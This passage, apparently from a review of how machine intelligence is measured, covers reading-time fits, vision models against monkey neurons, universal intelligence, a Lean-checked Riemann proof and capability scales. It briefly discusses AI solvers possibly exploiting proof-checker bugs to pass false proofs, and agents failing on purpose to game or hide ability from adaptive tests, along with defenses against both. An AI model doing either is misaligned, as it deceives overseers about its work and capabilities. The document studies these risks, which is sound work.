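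Oh, Yue and Schuler (2024), in *Frequency Explains the Inverse Correlation of Large Language Models' Size*, tested this explanation on four model families and four sets of reading times. They sorted the words into fifths by frequency, and in all four datasets the decline in fit was steepest for the rarest fifth. They also followed one family through its training on about 300 billion tokens. Oh (2023), in *Transformer-Based Language Model Surprisal Predicts Human Reading Times Best*, had found that the fit usually peaks after about two billion tokens. Learning to predict rare words made the models more like readers until that point, but further learning made them less so, and the larger models diverged faster.

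In the GPT-Neo family, surprisal from GPT-Neo-125M fitted reading times best, and this small model had already beaten every human player at guessing tokens. The larger models were even better at predicting tokens, which made them resemble human readers less. Their excess skill lowered their scores even though the test had no judge and didn't require them to pass as human.

### Human-like signals inside large models

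A language model processes text through a series of layers, and its prediction normally comes from the last one. *Large Language Models Are Human-Like Internally* (Kuribayashi, Oseki and colleagues, 2025) argues that earlier researchers were wrong to look only at the last layer. Researchers can apply the model's final step to the numbers in an earlier layer to extract the prediction the model would make if it stopped there.

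Kuribayashi and colleagues compared the layers of 21 language models with 15 sets of human data. When they used each model's best layer, the larger models generally matched people as well as the smaller ones did, or better. In one set of eye-tracking data, surprisal from the first fifth of the layers improved the fit about 3.6 times as much as surprisal from the last fifth. Large models have more layers and so more chances to match people by luck, but this doesn't explain the whole result, because in models with over a billion parameters, typically about 80% of the inner layers fitted reading behaviour better than the best final layer in the same family. Larger models still matched people less well on a task where people chose between two possible next words, and on eye-tracking data in several languages other than English.

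So a large model may contain something like a human reader's expectations and then refine them beyond what a reader could, but a judge who sees only the model's output would see the refined version.

Michaelov and Levy (2026), in *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best*, suggest why cruder predictions fit reading times better. People usually look at a word for less than 250 milliseconds, which leaves little time to work out how it fits the whole sentence. Reading times may therefore depend mostly on simple statistics, such as how often a word follows the one before it. They tested three model families at many stages of training. The more closely a model's predictions matched these simple statistics, the better they fitted reading times.

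They also note that stronger models better predict some other signs of how people process language, such as the N400, an electrical response in the brain that peaks about 400 milliseconds after a word appears. *Reader Proficiency Shapes Layer-wise Surprisal Profiles* (2026) describes a similar division inside the models, where early layers best match ordinary reading and later ones best match people's difficulty with complicated grammar. So larger models have not become less human-like in every respect, even though they have become worse at predicting how long people look at words.

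Even for reading times, the result depends on the text. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Analysis of the Predictive Power of LM Surprisal*, trained Chinese models of five sizes on the same 30 billion tokens and compared them with three sets of eye-tracking data. The table gives the improvement in log-likelihood for the total time spent on each word. The datasets differ in size, so figures can be compared only within a row.

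| Text | 14 million parameters | 70 million | 160 million | 410 million | 1.4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detective novel | 1,216 | 2,219 | 2,506 | 2,610 | 2,642 |
| News reports | 365 | 488 | 508 | 396 | 396 |
| Encyclopedia-style passages | 100 | 103 | 100 | 68 | 28 |

On the encyclopedia-style passages, the largest model lost nearly three quarters of the best improvement, but on the novel, larger models always did better. A still larger model might have done worse on the novel too, since the largest one tested was small by current standards. The English studies stopped at 66 billion parameters and used models trained only to predict text, so they don't show how well today's chat systems would match human readers.

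### Image recognition and the monkey brain

Vision researchers measure resemblance differently. They record cells in a monkey's inferior temporal cortex, a brain region that helps it recognise objects, while the monkey looks at pictures. They show the same pictures to a neural network and look for a weighted sum of its internal values that predicts how strongly each cell responds. Then they test the prediction on new pictures. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual responses, adjusted for random variation in the cells.

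In the early 2010s, networks that were better at recognising objects also better predicted the activity of monkey brain cells. Linsley, Rodriguez and colleagues (2023), in *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models*, compared 135 networks with recordings from two monkeys and found that the trend had reversed. A network that correctly labelled 74.3% of ImageNet pictures predicted the cells' activity as well as one that correctly labelled 84.9%.

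Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025), in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, found a similar reversal on three benchmarks. On the best-known one, the match with monkeys' cells improved until networks reached about 70% accuracy on ImageNet, then got worse. At its peak, the best networks explained about half of the variation in the cells' responses. The researchers also tested several hundred networks from a public library, of which 111 recognised objects about as accurately as people and four did better. EVA-02, a superhuman network from 2023, matched the cells only as well as MobileNetV3, from 2019, so nobody could tell from those two scores which network was superhuman.

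The networks also came to use different parts of the picture from people. In an online game, people marked the areas that helped them recognise an object, and researchers compared these with the pixels that most affected a network's answer. *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans* (2022) reports that across 84 networks, the match got worse as accuracy rose. Linsley, Feng and Serre say that the more accurate networks relied on features such as background textures and labels in the picture. A network that recognises an object from a watermark may score well on ImageNet but fail on a photograph without one.

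The evidence for an actual decline is open to dispute. Gokce and Schrimpf (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*, trained more than 600 networks under controlled conditions. As they increased the scale, the match with brain activity levelled off, while the match with behaviour kept improving. Linsley and colleagues had used ready-made networks that differed in design, training data and other ways, so greater accuracy may not have caused the decline they found. Their 2023 recordings also covered only 14 pictures per monkey and cells from areas chosen for their response to faces. The safer conclusion is that the match with brain activity stops improving, not that it must get worse. Either way, among the best networks, a closer match no longer indicates higher accuracy.

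Similar behaviour doesn't imply a similar method. If a person and a network each label 95% of pictures correctly, they have to agree on at least 90% of them, however differently they work. Accuracy explains only part of the improving match, because Linsley, Feng and Serre cite earlier research in which the networks' mistakes had also become more human-like. Perfect accuracy would also limit agreement, since a network that labelled every picture correctly would agree with this person on only 95% of them. A network that copied all the person's labels, including the mistakes, would agree on every picture.

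### Training for resemblance

Researchers can make a network more human-like by rewarding it during training for resembling people. The neural harmonizer, one such method, penalises a network both for wrong labels and for relying on different parts of a picture than people do. It is meant to preserve accuracy. Linsley, Rodriguez and colleagues trained six networks this way, and these predicted the responses of the monkeys' cells better than any other network the team tested. A network can therefore recognise objects well without becoming less human-like, though it may become less so when training rewards only correct labels.

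Centaur, which Marcel Binz and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2025, applies the same idea to human choices. They fine-tuned a language model from Meta on more than 10 million choices that about 60,000 people had made in 160 psychology experiments. Centaur then predicted the choices of people it hadn't seen better than existing psychological models did, and it also worked on some new kinds of experiment. The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and other critics replied that a model can predict people's choices without working the way people do. They pointed out that Centaur can recall far longer strings of digits than any ordinary person. Training had made it resemble people in experiments like those it learned from, but hadn't given it human limits in general.

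### Captions, colours and eye movements

Models can also seem human on many tasks without special training. *Can Machines Imitate Humans?*, the 2025 version of a Harvard-led study by Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues, covers three language tasks and three vision tasks. In the vision tasks, people and machines named the main colour in a picture, listed three objects in it, or produced a series of eye movements over it. Judges usually saw one answer at a time and said whether it came from a person or a machine.

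The researchers averaged the share of human answers that judges recognised as human and the share of machine answers they recognised as machine-made. Guessing would give an average of 50%. The researchers also trained simple statistical classifiers to do the judging. The table gives the results for four of the tasks.

| Task | Human judges | Trained classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Picture captions | 57% | 78% |
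| Conversation | 57% | 66% |
| Naming objects | 58% | 81% |
| Eye movements | 57% | 80% |

Human judges did little better than chance, but the classifiers show that the machines' answers still differed from people's. In the conversation task, the classifier classified single sentences, while the human judges read the whole exchange.

The format also mattered. When judges asked their own questions live, they identified GPT-3.5 every time. Zhang and colleagues suggest that judges may have recognized it because it refused some questions and discussed technical points in chemistry and physics too easily. When the researchers replaced it with a Llama model with its safeguards turned off, judges began to make mistakes.

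Zhang and colleagues found only a weak link between imitation and the usual measures of performance, but this is limited evidence that imitation is unrelated to general ability. They compared the two on picture captions, where the usual measures count how much a caption overlaps with captions that people wrote, so both scores reward closeness to people in different ways. General ability may well help with imitation. GPT-4o, a broadly capable model, attempted all six tasks without special training, and judges averaged between 44% and 56% against it.

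Zhang and colleagues imagine a picture of a dog so well hidden that people mistake it for a wolf. A machine that correctly labels it "dog" resembles people less than one that makes their mistake. Once a machine correctly labels every picture that people do, it can improve only on pictures that people get wrong, and each further correct answer makes it less like them.

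## Scoring without a human reference

Once a machine can label every picture that people can, measuring its further improvement requires a source of right answers other than people's behaviour. Some theorists have sought one in mathematical definitions of intelligence that cover people among many other things. Other researchers have used questions whose answers a computer program can check, even if no person could have found them.

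### Adding up every possible environment

The best-known mathematical definition of intelligence comes from Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's *Universal Intelligence* (2007). It formalizes the idea that intelligence is "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments".

An agent here is anything that chooses actions, such as a program or a person pressing buttons. After each action, the environment returns an observation and a reward, which is a number from 0 to 1. Chess, a maze or a day's trading can all take this form if success brings a reward. The agent is not told the goal and has to learn from the rewards what works.

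Legg and Hutter define the universal intelligence of an agent π as

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ).

The sum runs over every environment μ that a computer could simulate. V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, and the definition includes only environments where this total cannot exceed 1. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment to a chosen computer, called the reference machine. The weight 2^(−K(μ)) halves with each extra bit in that program.

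There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all count equally. Legg and Hutter give simpler ones more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the facts. For example, most people would continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, but the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 produces the same four numbers followed by 58. An intelligent agent should bet on the simpler rule, and with these weights, agents that do so score better on average.

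### A world with two environments

Suppose only two environments existed, both adapted from examples in *Universal Intelligence*. In the first, the agent chooses "up" or "down" in each round and earns a reward only if it switches from its previous choice (the choice before the first round counts as "down"). The reward is ½ in the first round, ¼ in the second, ⅛ in the third and so on. An agent that always switches earns 1 in total, and one that chooses at random earns ½ on average.

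The second environment is a playground slide. At the bottom, the agent can rest for a small reward, or climb for no reward and slide down in the next round. Sliding earns ¼ in the second round, ⅛ in the third and so on, and resting earns a sixteenth of what sliding would earn in the same round. An agent that considers only its next reward always rests and earns 1/16 in total. An agent that plans one step further climbs whenever it can and earns ⅓.

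Suppose the shortest programs for the two environments are 3 and 5 bits long on reference machine A, which gives weights of 1/8 and 1/32, and 5 and 3 bits long on reference machine B. If we ignore the time agents need to learn the rules, their scores are as follows.

| Agent | Switching game | Slide | Score on machine A | Score on machine B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acts at random | 0.5 | 0.225 | 0.070 | 0.044 |
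| Remembers its last action but doesn't plan | 1 | 0.063 | 0.127 | 0.039 |
| Plans but doesn't remember | 0.5 | 0.333 | 0.073 | 0.057 |
| Remembers and plans | 1 | 0.333 | 0.135 | 0.073 |

This calculation uses no human reference. A person could take the test like any other agent, but a machine that earned more reward would score higher. Slowing down or making mistakes on purpose would only lose reward. The score also does not depend on how an agent works inside, so alien competence counts as much as human competence. *Universal Intelligence* leaves open how well people would do. Much of the human brain is specialised for processing sensory input, and some learning programs might outscore it across all environments.

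The definition does have an upper limit, which Legg and Hutter say is the score of a theoretical agent called AIXI. Before each action, AIXI considers every computable environment it might be in, weights each one by its simplicity and its fit with experience so far, and picks the action with the highest expected reward. No computer could run AIXI, so no real machine will reach the limit.

### The reference machine and the weights

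Nobody can calculate an agent's universal intelligence exactly, because no program can work out K for every environment. If someone finds a 500-bit program for an environment, K is at most 500, but there is no general way to rule out a shorter program. Legg and Hutter accept this and say they offer a definition, not a practical test. They compare it to defining a random sequence as one with no pattern at all. No set of checks can establish that a sequence has no pattern, and if mathematicians defined randomness as passing certain checks, someone could construct a patterned sequence that passed them all. Developers can similarly tune a system to any fixed set of test questions.

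The choice of reference machine is a more serious difficulty. *Universal Intelligence* calls K "nearly independent" of this choice because a program that makes one machine imitate another has a fixed length, so switching machines adds at most that many bits to any K. A few bits make little difference to a K in the thousands, but the weights depend on 2^(−K), so a two-bit change in K changes a weight fourfold. In the table, the agent that remembers scores higher than the agent that plans when machine A is the reference, but with machine B it scores lower than both the planning agent and random action. The theory doesn't specify which machine is the right one.

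Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010), in *Measuring universal intelligence*, raise the further problem that simple environments get almost all the weight. The 16 or so environments with programs of at most 4 bits would account for about 95% of it, so a genius who was careless with simple things would score badly. Similarly, all environments of 20 bits or more together have less than two millionths of the weight. Two agents that both did perfectly in everything simpler could therefore hardly differ in score, even if only one of them could run a research laboratory. Although the measure has no ceiling at human level, it saturates long before it reaches the abilities people worry about.

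Legg and Hutter's measure also gives little credit for a narrow skill. They say that Deep Blue, the IBM computer that played chess at world-champion level, would score very low because chess has a tiny weight and Deep Blue could do nothing else. A program that could only break into computer networks would also score very low, however good it was at that. The score may be right about the program's general intelligence, but it wouldn't reflect the danger to those networks.

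Some critics reject the reason for the weights altogether. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) praises the attempt at a definition as conscientious but does not accept the appeal to Occam's razor. Preferring simple explanations may be good advice for an agent, but that doesn't mean success in simple environments should count for more, and the environments where a powerful system could do the most harm are not simple.

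### A test that adapts to anything

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe tried to turn the definition into a test for any person, animal or machine, at any level of ability and any speed. They called it an anytime test because the tester can stop it at any time and still have an estimate, which improves the longer the test runs.

They replaced K with a related quantity that a computer can calculate. They also kept only environments in which an agent can always still affect its rewards, which excludes, for example, an environment that gives the same reward whatever the agent does. Rewards run from −1 to 1, and the environments are balanced so that acting at random earns 0 on average.

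The test starts with the simplest environments and gives the agent about a microsecond in the first one. The next environment is more complex if the agent earns positive rewards and simpler if it earns negative ones. The time allowed grows throughout, so a fast program can start at once, while a person sees nothing useful until the time slots reach seconds or minutes. The test never repeats an environment, so the agent can't memorise answers.

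Hernández-Orallo and Dowe also considered two ways an agent might cheat. It might do well on easy tasks, then fail slightly on purpose to be sent back to more easy ones. They made each drop in difficulty proportional to the reward lost, so an agent has to give up reward to return to the easy tasks. An agent might also make one lucky move and then stop. To prevent this, they dropped the agent's latest rewards from its average as time passes without any action, so its score falls to 0 if it never acts again. These rules work against an agent that wants a high score but can't expose one that wants a low score, because an agent that fails everything on purpose stays in the simplest environments with the agents that can do no better.

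### Twenty people against a simple learner

A year later, Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues (2011), in *Comparing humans and AI agents*, tried a simplified version of the test, without adaptive difficulty or any measure of speed. They gave it to 20 PhD students and staff from a university department and to Q-learning, a standard program that keeps a table of how much reward each action has brought in each situation and usually picks the action with the best record.

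Each test had seven exercises, in which the player moved among three to nine connected cells. Two other characters, Good and Evil, moved in a repeating pattern, leaving positive and negative rewards in the cells they visited. The player had to work out which was which and predict where they would go. People saw coloured squares and neutral symbols on a screen, because a skull and crossbones for Evil would have given them an advantage. The test took 350 moves, or perhaps 20 minutes for a person.

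Q-learning averaged 0.259 and the people averaged 0.237, a difference well within what chance would produce. There was no clear difference at any of the seven sizes either. Both did worse when the pattern was more complex, so the scores reflected something about task difficulty.

Insa-Cabrera and colleagues took the tie as evidence against their test. They didn't consider Q-learning very intelligent, so a test that scored it level with university researchers had missed most of what separates them. The experiment did favour the program in some ways. The team had chosen its settings by trying 400 combinations on similar tasks, and they erased its memory between exercises, which they couldn't do with people. But they thought the main fault was the choice of environments, which favoured simple ones and so left little room for building on earlier knowledge or dealing with others who react to one's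 actions. *Turing Tests with Turing Machines*, by Hernández-Orallo, Insa-Cabrera and colleagues, later added that human intelligence developed among other intelligent beings, which hardly ever appear in randomly generated environments.

I find this reasoning sound, but it still depends on people. The researchers removed the human reference from the scoring, then used common knowledge about people to judge whether the scores made sense. That is a reasonable way to check a new instrument, just as the first thermometers had to agree with people about what was hot. But it can't show whether the instrument is right about systems far beyond people, because nobody has an independent opinion of those systems to compare it with.

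### Chollet's case for human-centred tests

François Chollet went further in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), arguing that only a human-centred test of general intelligence is meaningful. In his view, human intelligence is general only across the kinds of task that people meet. For example, people are good at spotting a short route through a set of points but bad at finding the longest one, although the two problems are almost identical in form. A test therefore has to specify a range of tasks, and the human range is the only one for which we know how to interpret the scores. Within that range, Chollet wanted to measure how efficiently a system learns new skills, given what it already knows and how much practice it gets.

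His own test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), uses puzzles that call for flexible problem-solving instead of specialised knowledge. Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard (2025), in *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research*, nevertheless class it with attempts at a universal intelligence test, because it is meant to compare very different systems on one scale.

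The tie between people and Q-learning supports Chollet, since the tasks had little connection to human life. But his argument is about which tasks belong in a test, and doesn't imply that human performance has to be the top mark. Hernández-Orallo, who favours measures that don't use people as the reference, objects that measuring against people limits what researchers can see beyond human level. His example of a task scored without a human standard is cancer diagnosis, which matters a great deal to people, yet a machine can score higher at it than any doctor.

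Oldenburg and colleagues describe a more radical position, which they call pluralism. A desert ant finds its way home by keeping track of how far and in which direction it has walked, a method that would fail badly in a forest. Pluralists think there is no single ability that ants and people have in different amounts, so ranking them is a mistake. The drawback is that almost any creature that survives then counts as intelligent in its own way, so the word distinguishes little. Oldenburg and colleagues infer that a pluralist would do better to study other properties, such as how dangerous a system is. I think that is good advice even for people who believe in a universal scale, because nobody has yet built one that works.

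### Setting, solving and verifying

A test without a human reference still needs someone to write the questions and something to mark the answers. Hernández-Orallo points out that researchers often overlook this work, or confuse it with answering the questions, and he calls this the "cognitive-judge problem". Setting a task, solving it and verifying the solution each take effort, and any of the three may be the hardest.

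Designing a small maze that is hard to escape takes some ingenuity, and solving it takes more, but anyone can see whether a robot has got out. Judging a translation of a poem, however, may take as much skill as producing it. Checking an answer can be hard even when a question has only one right answer. A driver can easily confirm that a route leads to the right town, but confirming that it is the best route requires comparing it with the alternatives.

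People can test abilities far beyond their own if they don't have to solve the problems they set and if the answers are easy to verify. When people have to solve the problems or verify the answers themselves, their own ability limits what the test can measure. In image recognition, for example, people labelled the pictures, so a machine that gets more of them "right" than an average person has agreed more often with other people's labels.

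### Seventeen million lines of Lean

The clearest case of verification without human judgement is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found with the company's language model, Claude, and released on 20 November 2026. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the points at which the zeta function equals zero. It implies a tight limit on how far the number of primes below a given size can differ from a simple estimate.

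Riemann posed his hypothesis, and mathematicians later wrote it out in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) reports on the project that produced the formal statement. Neither posing nor formalizing the hypothesis required anyone to know how to prove it. The formalization did need great care, because a mistake could have made the statement weaker than the real hypothesis, and even a perfect proof of it would then have been worth little.

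Alpöge and Claude worked out the proof over several months. Alpöge chose the general approach, but Claude was far ahead of him by the end. They produced 175,187 files containing about 17 million lines of Lean. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that Alpöge released no version for human readers because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. Reading the code at one line every ten seconds, day and night, would take more than five years.

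Computers verified the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis within a day. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, records that one independently written checking program accepted the whole proof in under 28 minutes. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof on 21 November, after confirming four things. Experts had already vetted the formal statement, which belongs to Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. Dozens of people had compiled the code without errors. Two separate tools had confirmed that the final theorem was exactly Mathlib's statement and not a similar-looking one. Several checking programs, written in different programming languages, had found every step valid. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, also found no errors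 in his own checks, which covered a more general version of the hypothesis as well.

The Lean checkers could not have found the proof themselves, and they did not compare it with anything a person had written. A machine that produced it in a Turing test would immediately be recognised as a machine. The checkers apply the same standard to a proof from a student, a Fields medallist or a machine whose reasoning nobody can follow.

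A draft proof of the usual kind shows the difference. In the same week, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page attempted proof of the hypothesis by Alessandro Masullo. Torres reports that readers using AI models found problems with it within hours. Even with this help, the readers had to understand the argument well enough to see where it went wrong, and finding no problems would not have settled whether it was correct.

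### Can a solver fool the checker?

A checker that a clever solver can fool is no better than a gullible judge in a chat test. *Riemann con leche* (2026), by the programmer Joachim Breitner, describes how worry about fooling proof checkers grew during 2026. AI models had become very good at finding software bugs, and people used them to find several in other checkers and in Lean's kernel, the small program that makes the final check on every proof. Some people wondered whether an AI might exploit such a bug to pass off a false proof, since that could be easier than finding a real one. Breitner had seen no AI do so unless someone asked it to.

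He responded by building a checker, con-leche, with a formal proof that it can't accept a false proof. That guarantee rests on the standard axioms of set theory, which are about as firm a foundation as mathematics has. The Lean and Mathlib communities ran con-leche and the other checkers on a plain record of the proof's steps, so that malicious code in the original files could not interfere. Few other fields could protect a test so thoroughly against the system being tested.

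### What a certified proof measures

Because verification is so reliable, the proof is firm evidence of superhuman skill in one respect. Mathematicians had tried to prove the hypothesis for more than 160 years before Alpöge and Claude succeeded. But the proof doesn't measure Claude's skill alone, because an expert guided the work and checking the proof can't show how much each of them contributed.

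A checker only accepts or rejects a proof, so it also can't measure how far beyond human ability the solver is. On 25 November a shorter proof of about 76,000 lines appeared, and Rubinstein's checks confirmed that too. It is more than 200 times shorter than the original, which most mathematicians would regard as a great improvement, but both versions get the same result from the checker. Length could serve as another scale with no human reference, though a crude one, since a short proof can be harder to follow than a long one.

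The checkers also don't show whether anybody understands the proof. Rubinstein has been writing a guide to it with help from several AI systems. By 22 November his draft had reached 265 pages and still relied on 13 intermediate claims that it didn't prove. The ability to explain a discovery to people is valuable, but a formal checker doesn't measure it.

A theorem that a system has already proved is of little use for comparing it with a stronger system, so the comparison needs harder problems. Mathematics has plenty of those, and people can state them without solving them. Someone still has to decide which problems are worth stating, because a computer can generate unproved statements endlessly and nearly all of them would be uninteresting.

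### When the answer key is wrong

Physicists have no equivalent of Lean for most of their work, so a test in physics usually compares answers with a key. For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished problems from specialists across theoretical physics. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less without AI. Many were variations on published work. One, for example, asked for the four-dimensional version of a calculation about black holes in a five-dimensional spacetime. The researchers turned the answers into numbers that are hard to guess, so that a computer could mark them.

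They ran five AI agents, each once with access to the web and once without.

| Model | Solved with web access | Solved without |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 | 46 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | 46 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 31 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 | 25 |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 | 26 |

With web access, GPT-6 Astra solved all but one problem, at an average cost of under $3 each. No model solved the remaining problem, which depended partly on wordplay.

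At first, GPT-6 Astra seemed to have got several more problems wrong. When the researchers reviewed these answers with the experts who had set the problems, they found subtle mistakes in the experts' solutions. Once the experts corrected these mistakes, all of these answers from GPT-6 Astra turned out to be right.

If the researchers had trusted the original key, human accuracy would have been the ceiling. Suppose experts got five of the 50 answers in a key wrong. A machine that makes no mistakes would score 90%, while one that makes exactly the experts' mistakes would score 100%. A Turing test similarly penalizes a machine that is too good at arithmetic, but here nobody asked the machine to behave like a person. The effect is easy to miss because a developer who saw a model stuck at 90% might conclude that it had reached the limit of its ability.

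Chandra and colleagues got past this ceiling because experts could recognise the right answer when they looked again after a disagreement. Verifying was easier than solving, though it still took people's time. A review like this can find errors in the answer key only where the machine's answer differs from it. If both contain the same mistake, the machine gets the mark and nobody checks the answer. The method also works only as long as experts can follow the machine's reasoning well enough to see that they were wrong.

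Unlike the people who stated the Riemann hypothesis in Lean, the experts also had to solve each problem before setting it, which limits how hard the problems can be. Chandra and colleagues describe their problems as "turn-the-crank" research, which extends an existing result with known techniques. They advised contributors who could solve an important open problem to publish the solution instead of submitting the problem. The best agent scores 98%, so the collection is close to saturation, although it still separates weaker models well. A harder version would need either problems that take experts weeks to solve, or problems whose answers someone can check without having solved them.

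### Where no checker exists

Before physicists can do a calculation with a definite answer, someone has to construct a theory, decide what to ask of it and turn the question into something that can be calculated. When a problem proves too hard, a good researcher finds an easier one that is still interesting. In the experience of Chandra and colleagues, current agents are not good at this, and the new problems they suggest tend to be about details that physicists find dull. The researchers admit that they can't quantify these observations and that others may have had different experiences.

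Nobody has a way to verify "taste" in research problems. Physicists broadly agree about what is interesting, but not completely, and using a panel of them to score it would bring back the human reference. If an AI system chose a line of research that every expert thought pointless but that proved right 20 years later, the panel would give it a low mark today. So when AI does worse on open-ended tasks than on checkable ones, part of the gap may come from how the tasks are scored.

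Hernández-Orallo proposes replacing human judges with machines that learn as they test. Such a judge would pick the questions that reveal most about each system, neither too easy nor too hard, and would improve with each system it examined. That could help where people are too slow or inconsistent to judge well. But a machine that learns to judge from people's verdicts inherits their blind spots, and training it any other way requires another source of right answers.

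Evaluators can score some answers, such as forecasts and diagnoses, by waiting to see whether they were right. But if that takes five years, the system will be obsolete long before the result arrives. Long-range planning is even harder to assess, because a company or government that follows a machine's advice for a decade sees only one outcome and can't rerun the decade with different advice. Skill at long-range planning could bring a strategic advantage, and a system might have a great deal of this skill before any score showed it.

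## Scales tied to human performance

Mathematical definitions of intelligence and computer checks of proofs need no human reference, but they give employers and governments little information about what a machine could do in a person's place. Human-anchored scales are meant to provide that information. They take their units or their top mark from human performance without requiring the machine to behave like a person, so they do not penalize it for being too fast or too accurate. Whether a machine gets credit for exceeding human level depends on the scale. One well-known scale stops at the level of a well-educated adult, while another measures tasks by the hours people need to complete them and has no top mark.

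### Ten domains at 10% each

In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) count an AI system as generally intelligent if its mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. They reason that people are the only existing example of general intelligence, so a test should look for the abilities that people have. They based their list of those abilities on Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from more than a century of data on how mental skills correlate.

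The list has ten domains, each contributing at most 10% to a machine's score. Each domain is divided into smaller abilities worth a few points each. General knowledge, for example, gives 2% each for common sense, science, social science, history and culture. Hendrycks and colleagues describe the tasks but don't fix the questions, so testers can use the best tests available, and developers can't raise the score just by training on a known set of answers. But two testers may give the same machine different scores.

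The published scores are as follows.

| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
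| Total | 27% | 57% |

In August 2026 the website of *A Definition of AGI* still gave only these two totals.

GPT-5 already had full marks in mathematics, so Claude, which later found most of a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, could not score higher. The speed domain has ten parts worth 1% each. Both models got the points for reading, writing and simple arithmetic, but none for the other seven parts, which include reacting to a signal and moving a mouse pointer. A model that reads a novel in seconds earns the same 1% for reading as a person who reads it quickly over a weekend.

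Suppose one machine matches a well-educated adult in eight of ten domains and scores zero in the other two. A second machine also scores zero in those two but is far better than every living expert in the other eight. Both get 80%. A well-educated adult who had mastered all ten domains would get 100%, though the second machine might be able to beat any team of such adults at hacking, arguing and research.

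Hendrycks and colleagues chose this cap on purpose. They say they are measuring abilities that educated individuals often have, not "a superhuman aggregate" of everybody's knowledge and skill. They want to find what a machine lacks, and they compare it to an engine, whose power is limited by its weakest part. They also warn of "capability contortions", where a machine uses a strength to cover for a weakness. For example, a model with no lasting memory can seem to remember a project by rereading all of it each time someone asks a question. This takes a lot of computation, and it stops working once a task has built up weeks of history.

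The cap is right for that purpose. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5, the total more than doubled while the score for long-term memory storage stayed at zero. If the mathematics score had no maximum, a developer could have reached a total of 100% by improving mathematics alone, and the total would not have shown whether memory had improved.

Even with the cap, the total can hide a serious gap. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that a machine could score 90% and still have "amnesia", so they advise reporting the ten domain scores alongside the total. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects to using a simple average, because it lets strength in one domain make up for failure in another. It proposes averages that are lower when the domain scores are uneven. One of these takes the square root of each domain's score, averages the roots and squares the result.

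| Machine | Ordinary average | Average of square roots, squared |
|---|---|---|
| At 80% of adult level in all ten domains | 80% | 80% |
| At adult level in eight, zero in two | 80% | 64% |
| Beyond every expert in eight, zero in two | 80% | 64% |

Combining a range of such averages gives GPT-5 about 24%. The new formula distinguishes the balanced machine from the other two, but not those two from each other, because the excess skill is removed before the averaging. Reporting all ten domains doesn't recover it either.

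Hendrycks and colleagues also don't suggest that a machine has to reach 100% before it becomes dangerous. They list several kinds of "strategically relevant" AI that could arrive before or after general intelligence, including systems that can design a pandemic pathogen, run a long cyber campaign against a power grid or carry out AI research without people. Such systems could lack some of the abilities that the scale counts, such as an ear for rhythm. The scale's makers left the detection of these dangers to other tests, so the total score alone isn't meant to serve as a warning.

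### "Superhuman" as a grade

The Levels of AGI, proposed in 2023 by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, include a grade above the best people. As *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) explains, the scheme separates depth (how well a system does a task) from breadth (how many kinds of task it can do). The higher grades of depth compare a system with skilled adults. A "competent" system does at least as well as the median, an "expert" one reaches the 90th percentile, a "virtuoso" reaches the 99th, and a "superhuman" one outperforms everybody.

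The scale by Morris and colleagues is better than a cap because it at least records that a machine has passed the best people. It also rates breadth separately, so a program can be superhuman at one thing and poor at the rest. Chess programs, for example, get the superhuman grade for narrow tasks. But no percentile is higher than 100, so the top grade has no divisions. A chess program that narrowly beats the world champion gets the same grade as one that could beat the champion after starting without a rook, and a program can improve for ten years without its grade changing. Chen, Belkin, Bergen and Danks describe a superhuman tier in *Nature* that requires revolutionary discoveries, but it also gives no way to compare two systems that have both reached it.

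### Measuring tasks in hours of human work

METR, a research nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, looked for a measure that could keep rising as models improve. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, the length of tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. A task's length is the time a skilled person needs to complete it, not the time the model takes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* notes that models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

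METR measures a task's length by paying professionals, typically about four, to attempt it and taking the geometric mean of the successful times. If two people finish in two hours and eight hours and two others give up, the task counts as four hours long. The model then attempts the same task, usually six times, and a program marks each attempt as a success or failure. Most of the tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.

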